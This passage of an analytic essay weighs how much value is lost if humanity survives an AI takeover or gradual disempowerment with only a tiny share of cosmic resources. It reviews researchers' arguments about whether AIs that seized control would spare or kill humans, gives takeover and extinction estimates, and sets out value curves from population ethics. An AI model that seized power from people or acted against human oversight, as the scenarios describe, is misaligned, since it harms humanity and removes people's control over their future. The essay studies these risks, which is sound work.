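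Rivals could lower the baseline as well. Any civilization now within 33 billion light years could reach some of the places that humanity could reach. We might not see it coming, since a civilization expanding at half the speed of light is already halfway here when it first becomes visible. As far as anyone can tell, no probes from other civilizations have arrived here, which is some evidence that humanity has few such neighbours. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards and found that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have arrived from more than 2.5 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number is 388 million. Civilizations that started later or farther away could still take a large part of the endowment.

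The greatest threat to a high baseline is that humanity may not survive long enough to use it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers a simple model in which each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) ÷ r

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%. In this model, a very high risk therefore undermines the claim that the future is astronomically valuable, though people who warn that the present risk is very high often make that claim too. Eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value, whatever the level of risk.

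Thorstad considers the possibility that v grows as humanity spreads by letting the value of a century grow with the square of its number. At a constant 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5 times the present century, because humanity is unlikely to survive to the more valuable later centuries. Its chance of surviving another 10,000 years is about one in five billion, and even a ship moving at light speed would not have left the Milky Way's neighbourhood by then.

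An astronomical baseline therefore depends on what Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through a few unusually dangerous centuries and will be far safer afterward if it survives them. The risk would have to fall very far, because even a risk of 0.01% per century leaves an expected future of only about a million years. To have an even chance of lasting 30 billion years, the time light takes to reach half of the available galaxies, humanity would have to reduce the risk to about two in a billion per century.

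Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown why this should happen. The best argument he finds is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people care less about extra consumption as they get richer, and so spend more on safety. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction fear new technologies. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a technology for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, but there is little reason to expect this when society currently neglects these risks.

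Ord offers a different reason for hope, which is that no local disaster can kill everyone once people live around many stars. This argument works well for asteroids and plagues, but less well for wars and ideologies that spread between settlements. Living around many stars also does not prevent a civilization's values from drifting until its original aims are lost. Nor does it protect people during the early stage, when everyone still lives in one place and the risk may be highest.

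Persistent risk lowers the future's total value, but it need not change the fraction lost when humanity keeps only a small share. Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so we have to extend the model to cover partial losses. Suppose humanity keeps 1% of its resources, each century is then worth 0.01v, and the risk per century stays the same. At 20% risk, the future's value falls from 4v to 0.04v. At 0.1%, it falls from 999v to 9.99v. The absolute loss is about 250 times as large in the second case, but the fraction lost is 99% in both.

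The risk might fall, however, if the AI systems that took most of the endowment also prevented humans from destroying themselves. If they cut the risk from 20% to 0.1% per century, a humanity with 1% of the resources would have a future worth 9.99v, more than double the 4v it could expect with all the resources and no protection. The two futures are equally good when humanity's share, s, is about 0.4%. Thorstad mentions the possibility that a single AI-backed authority could end the time of perils, but sets it aside as too large a question for his paper. The protection would also have to last, and people who could not regain control would have little power to ensure that.

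## How likely humans are to survive with a small share

AI systems that seized control of Earth could let everyone die, or they could leave people a star or two. Several researchers think that some people would probably survive. AIs that took over against our wishes would presumably not care much about us, but keeping humans alive would take very little of their resources.

Nothing like this has ever happened, so nobody can measure how often it ends in extinction. All the probabilities in this debate are judgements, and most of the people who give them say so.

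### What it would cost to keep humans alive

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares explains why an AI indifferent to people would kill them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a *Dyson sphere*, Earth would freeze. It could also burn the planet's plants and animals for energy. By his rough recollection, a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The extra energy would let the AI launch its probes sooner and reach a few more galaxies before they moved out of range.

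Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, replied to Soares that the argument should be quantified. He guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its total resources by killing humanity, mostly by avoiding delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano thought that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. The energy in the biosphere is negligible by comparison.

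Ryan Greenblatt gives a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, so the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could ever reach. Ord's rate of loss, one part in 5 billion a year, supports this. At that rate, the AIs would lose one part in 60 billion from a month's delay and only a billionth from a five-year delay.

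The resources needed to keep people alive depend on the method. Greenblatt thinks that protecting Earth's whole environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources. Moving people into shelters while the oceans boil would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as digital minds might take only a trillionth, which is what a delay of less than two days would lose at Ord's rate. Greenblatt counts being digitized this way as survival only for people who consent to it or would accept it on reflection.

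Once the AIs had accepted the delay, giving people a star would use very little more of the endowment. One star is 10^-22 of the endowment, and a month's delay loses over 100 billion times as much. Giving humanity 1% of the endowment, however, would use 600 million times as much as the delay loses. An AI could therefore care enough to keep humans alive, and even to let them live well around their own star, without caring nearly enough to give them a large share.

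### Whether an AI would pay

The AI needs some reason to spare humans, even if doing so would take very few of its resources. It might care about them a little for their own sake, or someone else might reward it for sparing them.

Christiano defends the idea that an AI might care slightly about humans by comparing AIs with people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend far more than that to preserve the environment, help aliens, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and he sees many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it. It could also come to dislike that civilization slightly. Because sparing humans would take so few resources, even a weak preference either way would determine whether the AI spared them.

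The reward could come from aliens who care about humans and whom the AI expects to meet one day. More speculatively, it could come from civilizations the AI will never meet, which could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over and give resources to the ones that treat their humans kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would then have a reason to be kind. Philosophers call this *acausal trade* because the two sides never communicate and each only predicts what the other will do. Soares grants that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he finds at least some of the acausal arguments confused.

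Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On the book's website, in "To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?", they respond to the argument that an AI would preserve humans because doing so would take so few of its resources. They write that you could easily keep forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't.

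They make the same point about sunlight. Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could easily do without it. But to let that light through, the AI would have to leave a gap in its collectors that followed Earth around the Sun. It would also have to direct the collectors' waste heat away from Earth to keep the planet from overheating. The AI could probably do this, but only deliberately. Even the 800 gigawatts that 8 billion human bodies need would go to something else unless the AI preferred keeping humans alive to every other use of the power.

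A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* repeats Yudkowsky's comparison of AIs to billionaires. One part in 2.2 billion of a $5 billion fortune is about $2, and you can't expect a billionaire to send you $2. Nesov replies that billionaires leave many problems unsolved because there are too many to pay for. He argues that there is only one humanity, that it is hard to overlook, and that the AIs could easily spare the resources to preserve it.

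The two sides agree that keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but they disagree about how easily an AI could come to care about humans at all. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something *like* humans. But he expects it to build an improved imitation and discard the originals, much as people who saved a wilderness might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals.

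Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI that took over would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive at about 85%, counting both concern for humans and trade. A commenter on his post puts it at 10–15% at most, with 5–10 percentage points for dealings with aliens and only 1 for preferences the AI acquired in training. The commenter argues that if developers could instil real concern for living humans, they would have solved so much of the alignment problem that the AI wouldn't have taken over.

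### Measuring the cost in stars

An AI that would rather have humans alive might still refuse to give up resources to keep them alive. A month's delay would lose it only a minute fraction of the endowment, but that fraction contains well over 100 billion stars, and the AI might weigh humanity against those stars directly. One critic of Greenblatt compares this to buying fruit. If a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple is worth five cents, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples, unless you also want variety.

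The commenter who allowed 10–15% gives a numerical example. The AI values killing a living person at −1, a star in its own use at +1,000, and a star in human use at +10. For this AI, killing all 8 billion people is as bad as losing 8 million stars. The commenter presents it as an AI that would slow its expansion to spare humanity but would give humans nothing more than they needed. At Ord's rate, however, 8 million stars become unreachable in a little over two minutes, so the AI would not accept a delay much longer than that. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each living person at more than about 20 stars.

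Greenblatt replied to the critic that he has a different kind of caring in mind, a willingness to spend some fixed fraction of one's resources, such as a billionth, however many one turns out to have. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. The critic answered that fixed fractions describe people and parliaments well but are a poor fit for AIs trained by trial and error to earn a reward.

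The argument that AIs would spare humans because doing so takes few resources therefore works only if AIs set aside some resources for things they care about only slightly. People do this, but they are a single example, and their preferences came from a very different process than AIs' preferences would.

### Survival with a tiny share as the default

Nesov considers survival with a tiny share the likely result if present AI development continues. People have driven many species extinct and keep other animals in factory farms, but Nesov thinks neither is a good precedent for how a superintelligence would treat humans. The species under threat today are costly or difficult to save, and farm animals suffer because people profit from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to exploit them, and it could protect them using few of its resources.

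On this view, AIs would need very little goodwill to let humanity survive. People who discovered a civilization of intelligent octopuses probably wouldn't let it die out if they could save it with few resources and no risk to themselves. Nesov thinks AIs could acquire a similar attitude from training on human writing, or from attempts at alignment that only partly succeed.

Nesov has put the chance of extinction at 15–30%, and has guessed that permanent disempowerment makes up about 90% of the rest. This implies a 63–77% chance that humans survive with a tiny share of resources, and less than a 10% chance of anything better. Survivors could live as well as their resources allowed, because a superintelligence would be limited by matter and energy, not skill.

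One commenter on Nesov's post objects that such an outcome requires the AIs to value humans within a very narrow range, since humanity would die out if they cared a little less and they would share real power if they cared a little more. Another critic similarly expects either extinction or something close to utopia.

The balance is much less delicate if AIs devote fixed fractions of their resources to minor concerns. A month's delay takes one part in 60 billion of an AI's resources, while a 1% share for humans takes 600 million times as much. An AI willing to give up any amount in between would leave humans alive with less than 1%. Survival with such a small share requires a delicate balance only if an AI's concern for humans tends to be either zero or large. Someone who agrees with Soares that slight concern is nearly as hard to produce as full alignment might expect this.

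Humanity's long-term survival also depends on the goodwill of the AIs and later of whatever replaces them. If the AIs had a 0.1% chance of withdrawing their protection in each century, humanity would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. Nesov assumes that the AIs could keep their successors' values from drifting, in which case even slight goodwill would continue indefinitely.

In the comments, Nesov also describes a way to preserve humanity that uses fewer resources. A sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die, then restart humanity at a more convenient time from genetic data and internet archives. Most people would call this extinction, although humanity would in some sense have a future.

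### Killing to gain power

The argument that an AI would lose little by sparing humans applies to an AI that already has full control. While AIs are still fighting for control, killing people may help them far more than a month of extra growth would.

Soares points out that a humanity capable of building one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier for the first to kill people than to watch them forever. Christiano considers this a minor issue for a very powerful AI, which could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A weak AI might not have that option, and might kill people to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to make sure they couldn't fight back.

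Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover. A lead of a few days adds almost nothing to the total resources AIs will ever have, but it could decide which AI gets them. Any AI that slowed down to spare humans would therefore risk losing those resources to a rival.

Greenblatt notes that killing people can also hurt an AI's own interests, for instance if it still needs human allies. He has been somewhat persuaded by the history of human coups, which usually kill only a small part of the population. Critics answer that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas AIs would not.

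A takeover that killed billions would not by itself cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that the collapse of civilization would not necessarily kill everyone. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so something further would have to kill the survivors. An AI that won its war could do this simply by expanding its industry. Whether humans went extinct would then depend on whether the AI was willing to accept the losses from delaying that expansion.

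### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt defines a *takeover* as AIs seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions, unless they gain it through deals with humans that they mostly honour. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to every human dying within 300 years. Rewriting people's minds against their will counts as killing them if it turns them into very different people.

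He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He multiplies the 85% chance that AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive by the 80% chance that a slight motivation is enough, which gives about 70%. A slight motivation might not be enough because the AIs are impatient, because they are racing each other, or because they never get around to such a small priority. He lowers the chance that it is not enough from 20% to 15% because there is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. Some AIs also might not want to expand quickly. He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

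He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that a high fraction of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | Not stated (25% of people die on average) | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%, which is the figure he uses. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected proportion of deaths is:

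0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

After a takeover, the AIs hold effectively all power, so surviving humans keep only what the AIs choose to leave them. Even an AI with the stronger motivation might leave them only a small share, for example a thousandth of the endowment, and keep the rest.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject and says he ran out of time to discuss in detail why AIs might want humans alive. That is a serious gap, because the result depends mostly on the 85%. If we replace it with 12%, which is in the critical commenter's range, the same method gives a 90% chance that industrial expansion fails to spare people, before allowing for AIs that don't want to expand.

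Another reader thinks that a takeover would be more likely to kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Humans would fight back if the oceans began to boil, so the AIs would either lose or kill everyone. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage in a crisis until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Air accidents show a similar pattern, since most kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

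This reader gives a 63% chance that a superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction or the survival of a small remnant in zoo-like conditions. If a takeover happens, the reader expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. But the 29% combines extinction with one form of survival with a small share, so we can't tell from it how likely either one is. The air-accident comparison has the same limitation, because it covers how many people die and not what the survivors own.

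### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could also lose most of their share slowly, without any AI seizing power, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. As AI does more of this work, institutions need people less, and people lose the leverage that kept institutions responsive to them. Each loss of influence makes others more likely. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to protect citizens from those companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become irreversible even if no AI ever planned it.

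Humans might keep all their legal property and still end up with a small share of total wealth. Suppose that humans and AIs each own half of all wealth, and that human wealth grows by 5% a year while AI wealth grows by 30%. After about 22 years, humans own less than 1% of the total. But they are nearly three times as rich as when they started, so they might not feel that anything has gone wrong.

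Greenblatt expects humans to keep power unless misaligned AIs take over or humans choose AIs as their successors, though he grants that humans could lose power to AIs in other ways. Nesov thinks that people pay too much attention to whether AIs gain power legitimately. A trade agreement can leave humanity with as little as a coup would, so Nesov would ask whether individual people end up with at least a star each. By that test, many futures that people describe as avoiding an AI takeover could still leave humanity with almost nothing.

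This route makes survival with a small share more likely than a study of takeovers alone would suggest, because it doesn't require killing anyone. But people who had lost all influence would face the same danger as the survivors of a takeover, since they would depend on AIs to keep spending resources on their survival.

### What the surveys and forecasts measure

The surveys with the most respondents don't distinguish between extinction and survival with a small share. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants. The question about the worst outcomes, as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of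 the human species".

AI Impacts carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to this question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About one in ten of those invited replied, and the group analysed answers from 1,580 researchers. It thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it used to find researchers to invite.

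A researcher who answered 10% might have meant 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. The word "similarly" is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks a comfortable life around one star is nothing like extinction could leave that future out of their answer, even if they thought it the most likely one.

Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models from 33 developers and also got an estimate of 10%. This is hardly independent support, because the models were probably trained on published surveys of experts.

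The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also uses the figure of 10%, but for the narrower possibility that AI kills all humans within a decade. In September 2026, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that he considers this estimate not unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of online polls from December 2025, asked about death and disempowerment separately. The questions assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The median answer was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one. One participant gave 15% for the catastrophe and 60% for disempowerment, reasoning that it is hard to imagine a superintelligence taking orders from biological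 humans in the long run. But only 12 people answered the question about mass death, and between five and seven answered each of the last three polls. A catastrophe with mass loss of life also need not be extinction, so the polls don't isolate the outcomes we need.

Christiano gave more detailed estimates in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% (15% by AIs that humans build and 7% by AIs that those AIs build later), and the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. By these estimates, about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which includes damage from wars, permanent dystopias and unwise commitments as well as takeovers. He warned that his numbers change from day to day and deserve only "0.5 significant figures".

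Christiano may be more worried now. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to rely less on intuition. He looks at how things turned out in *reference classes*, which are groups of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. For example, he examines how many other species died out when a more capable species appeared, and how much of their resources it took. He also considers earlier inventions, known threats to humanity, defective products, and the power of governments and corporations over individuals.

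The mean chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 is between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on how he combines these classes. The mean figure for AGI's control of humans' current resources is about 16–26%. This suggests that AIs are more likely to take resources than to wipe us out, but AIs that control a quarter of today's resources would still leave us with the other three quarters.

These are also the resources humans hold on Earth, and a species that takes a quarter of a planet in its first few decades may take much more later. Freitas-Groff says he used his own judgement to choose and weight the classes, and he offers the results only as a starting point. For new species, his arithmetic mean for the share of other species that go extinct is 6.7%, and his geometric mean is 0.5%.

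These estimates concern different outcomes, so the percentages are not directly comparable:

| Estimate | Outcome | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | About 10% |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Mass loss of life, given AGI | Median 15% |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Disempowerment without mass loss of life, given AGI | Median 15% |
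| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction, given a takeover | 25% |
| Freitas-Groff | AGI causes extinction by 2070 | Means of 0.03–4% |
| Freitas-Groff | Share of present human resources under AGI's control | Means of 16–26% |

If we combine Christiano's 22% estimate for a takeover with Greenblatt's 25% estimate for extinction after one, we get a 5.5% chance of extinction through takeover and a 16.5% chance that some humans survive a takeover with a small share. If 90% of takeovers ended in extinction instead, the chances would be about 20% and 2%. The total is 22% either way, so reporting only the total hides a roughly eightfold difference in the chance of survival with a small share. Neither calculation includes futures in which humans lose their share gradually.

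## How value depends on the size of the share

Suppose humanity ends up with two galaxies out of twenty billion. Some people would think this nearly as good as having all of them, and others would think it nearly as bad as extinction. They could agree on the size of the endowment and the probability of every outcome and still disagree about how much humanity has lost.

Let V(s) be the value of a future in which humanity keeps a share s of the resources. Extinction has a value of 0, and control of all the resources has a value of 1. We assume for now that the rest of the resources produce nothing of value, and that humanity uses each unit it keeps equally well, however many it has.

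### What the numbers mean

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure value with gambles. They define an ideal future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the ideal future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

A share is worth 0.01 if keeping it for certain is exactly as good as a 1% chance of the whole endowment and a 99% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks one star is worth 0.01 should prefer the gamble whenever the chance of getting the whole endowment is above 1%.

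The method works only for people who can rank any two prospects and whose rankings of gambles are consistent. Under some moral views, certain outcomes can't be compared, so not every share has a number. The method also doesn't imply that anyone may take the gamble. A person can think the gamble offers the better prospect and still think it wrong to risk other people's lives on it.

### Four possible curves

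Value could grow with the share in many ways. Four simple functions cover most of the range:

- Linear: V = s
- Square root: V = √s
- Logarithmic: V = ln(1 + s/k) ÷ ln(1 + 1/k)
- Bounded: V = s ÷ (s + k)

The constant k is 10^-22, or about one star system. In the bounded function, k is the share that gives humanity half the greatest possible value. In the logarithmic function, once the share is well above k, each tenfold increase in resources adds about 0.045 to the value.

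| Share s | Roughly equal to | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-22 | One star system | 10^-22 | 10^-11 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| 10^-10 | Two galaxies | 10^-10 | 10^-5 | 0.55 | Almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 200 million galaxies | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.91 | Almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 billion galaxies | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.99 | Almost 1 |

If value grows with the square root of resources, humanity needs four times the resources to get twice the value. Two galaxies are still worth only a hundred-thousandth of the whole. A small share is worth little even with mildly diminishing returns, because the shares in the table span nearly 22 orders of magnitude and the square root only reduces this to about 11.

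Returns would have to diminish very steeply for two galaxies to be worth half as much as everything. If value follows a curve of the form V = s^a, where s is the share of resources humanity keeps, a would have to be about 0.03. Doubling humanity's resources would then add just 2% to the value of its future, whether it went from one star to two or from a billion galaxies to two billion.

The logarithmic and bounded functions give small shares much higher values, but those values depend on k, and no physical fact determines what k should be. If k is the size of Earth's holding, 5 × 10^-32, the logarithmic value of one star rises from 0.014 to 0.30 and its bounded value rises from 0.5 to almost 1. If k is 1% of the endowment, two galaxies are worth only about 10^-8 even on the bounded function. So even if value has a ceiling, a small share is nearly as good as everything only if the ceiling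 is low enough for that share to get close to it.

### The case for linear value

Suppose two galaxies are just alike, each full of people whose lives go well. They are so far apart that the two populations will never meet, and neither makes the other worse off. If one population makes the universe better by some amount, it is hard to see why the other should add any less.

The principle behind this is *separability*. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) call a view separable if its ranking of two populations never depends on a third population that exists either way. Nearly all the separable views they examine are also *additive*, meaning they give each life a value based on how well it goes and add up the values.

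Total utilitarianism is additive, and so are *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to improvements for people who are badly off, and *critical-level utilitarianism*, which counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. On each of these views, a hundred times as many equally good lives are worth a hundred times as much, provided the lives are good enough to count as improvements.

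If the number of lives is proportional to the resources available, value is proportional to the share of resources kept. On this assumption, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Value could instead grow faster than resources, for instance if very large minds had better lives per unit of matter. A small share of the resources would then produce an even smaller share of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such views very implausible.

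Life in the Milky Way could still be wonderful. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world without any of its harm and pain might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

### Common-sense utopia and the case for a ceiling

If value is linear in resources, people should give up a wonderful future for a small chance of a much bigger one. To test this, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call *Common-sense utopia*, which also appears in *Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi.

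A hundred billion people are alive at any time, and they can live on Earth or elsewhere. They are wonderfully happy, and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can join any of a wide range of cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. Animals and digital beings suffer very little.

Suppose we could exchange Common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance that humanity soon dies out painlessly. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their common-sense intuitions, no possible future is good enough to make the gamble worth taking. On a linear view, if the prize is the whole endowment and Common-sense utopia stays within the Solar System, the gamble is far better, even if the chance of winning is only 0.001%.

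But this intuition alone doesn't show that a small share is nearly as good as everything. To reject a 0.1% chance of the whole endowment, we only need to value Common-sense utopia at more than 0.001. Under the logarithmic function, one star is worth 0.014, so someone who accepts this function will also reject the gamble, even though they believe that confinement to one star loses nearly 99% of the possible value.

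MacAskill and Assadi also make the stronger claim that, from a common-sense perspective, this utopia has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill set its value at 0.8 for people who believe value has a ceiling. If the utopia uses one star, the bounded function equals 0.8 when k is a quarter of a star system.

A ceiling on value also helps with a problem in decision theory. In the *St Petersburg game*, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every head. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximizes expected value should pay any finite price to play. More generally, such a person should give up something certain and very good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. If value has a ceiling, no prize can justify a large sacrifice when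 the chance of winning is small enough.

We have reason to distrust the feeling that Common-sense utopia is close to the best possible. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then raise their standards when they get it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest we may judge imagined societies in the same way. A lack of scale would be especially easy to overlook, because the inhabitants of a small utopia would be no happier if there were more of them, and people who never exist can't object.

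### How distant populations change the curve

If the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, how much humanity can add depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that the best choice today could then depend on how well people lived in ancient societies, or on how many aliens live on planets we will never see.

It also weakens the case for settling for a small share, because distant populations can make a bounded view behave like a linear one. Tarsney and Thomas show this first for *average utilitarianism*, the view that a population's value is its average welfare.

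Suppose ten billion people exist, all with a welfare of 1. We can either raise their welfare to 2 or add a trillion new people with a welfare of 1.5. Raising their welfare gives an average of 2, and adding people gives just under 1.5, so an average utilitarian would choose to help the existing people. Now suppose there are also 100 billion people elsewhere, whose welfare is 1 whatever we do. Helping the ten billion raises the overall average only to 1.09, but adding the trillion raises it to 1.45, so the average utilitarian should now add people.

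Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as this *background population* grows, average utilitarianism converges to critical-level utilitarianism, with the background's average welfare as the threshold. They prove the same for *variable-value* views, on which additional lives count for less in a larger population. But on these views, adding people can make the universe worse. For example, adding lives at welfare 1.5 would do so if the background were large enough and its average welfare were 1.6.

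One view they examine never comes to agree with an additive view in this way. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. One odd result is that if enough people already have a welfare of 100, adding someone with a welfare of 99.9 makes the world worse, simply because so many lives are slightly better.

The four curves are also affected by distant populations. Let B be the amount of good elsewhere, measured in endowments, so that B = 1 means as much good as humanity could produce with everything within its reach. For the bounded function, the value that humanity adds with a share s, as a fraction of what it would add with the whole endowment, is

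s(1 + B + k) ÷ (s + B + k)

This is the original bounded function with k replaced by B + k, rescaled so that the whole endowment is still worth exactly 1. A large background therefore has the same effect as a high ceiling. Repeating the calculation for all four functions with B = 1 gives these values:

| Share s | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-22 | 10^-22 | 1.2 × 10^-22 | 1.4 × 10^-22 | 2 × 10^-22 |
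| 10^-10 | 10^-10 | 1.2 × 10^-10 | 1.4 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The value of two galaxies on the bounded function falls from almost 1 to one five-billionth. All four functions give values within a factor of two of each other.

The result depends on how much good there is elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. They think it is plausibly orders of magnitude larger than the whole population of the region we could affect. The bounded curve is nearly straight over its whole length only if this larger estimate is right. If B is 0.01, two galaxies are worth 10^-8 of the value of the whole endowment, but 1% of the endowment is worth about half of that value.

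Someone who wants to keep the ceiling could apply it only to the difference humanity makes and ignore everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach or exceed every level of goodness, and more likely for some levels.

For example, suppose distant aliens are equally likely to produce 0 or 10 units of good. One plan adds 1 unit in either case, so the universe ends up with 1 or 11. A rival plan adds 11.1 units if the aliens produce nothing and destroys 8.9 if they produce 10, so the universe ends up with 11.1 or 1.1. The rival plan is better for the universe as a whole, because its higher and lower totals are each 0.1 units greater. But if large gains by humanity count for little because of the ceiling, and losses count in full, the plan that adds 1 unit ranks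 higher.

### Suffering and the ceiling

Anyone who thinks value has a ceiling must also decide how to count suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider applying the ceiling to good and bad things separately, then subtracting the bad from the good. Suppose humanity fills the entire endowment with good lives, except for one star system where life is terrible. With the bounded function and equal weights, the good counts for almost 1 and the bad for 0.5, which leaves about 0.5, the same as a single star system of good lives and nothing else. If life were terrible in two of the 10^22 star systems, the total would fall to about 1/3. A small share could then be better than a large one, because a small civilization might find it easier to eliminate suffering.

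The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. A million galaxies of good lives can then cancel out a million galaxies of equally bad ones, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would turn this into a future with at least half of the best feasible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a small change shouldn't make so much difference.

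A more serious problem arises if there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the Solar System's resources support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A new technology would either make this hell ten times larger or end it painlessly. They find it plausible that ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, in which case we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. However bad a hell is, making it much bigger seems to make it at least twice as bad, so they conclude that there is no limit to how bad the future can be.

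If Common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling on value, then a universe devoted to suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10^22 chance of such a universe would make humanity's survival worse in expectation than extinction.

On the same assumptions, a small share could be better than the whole endowment. If one star is worth 0.8, controlling all the others adds at most 0.2 but multiplies the suffering that humanity could cause by 10^22. If nobody else used the other stars, disempowerment would prevent humanity from causing suffering on that scale, and little value would be lost.

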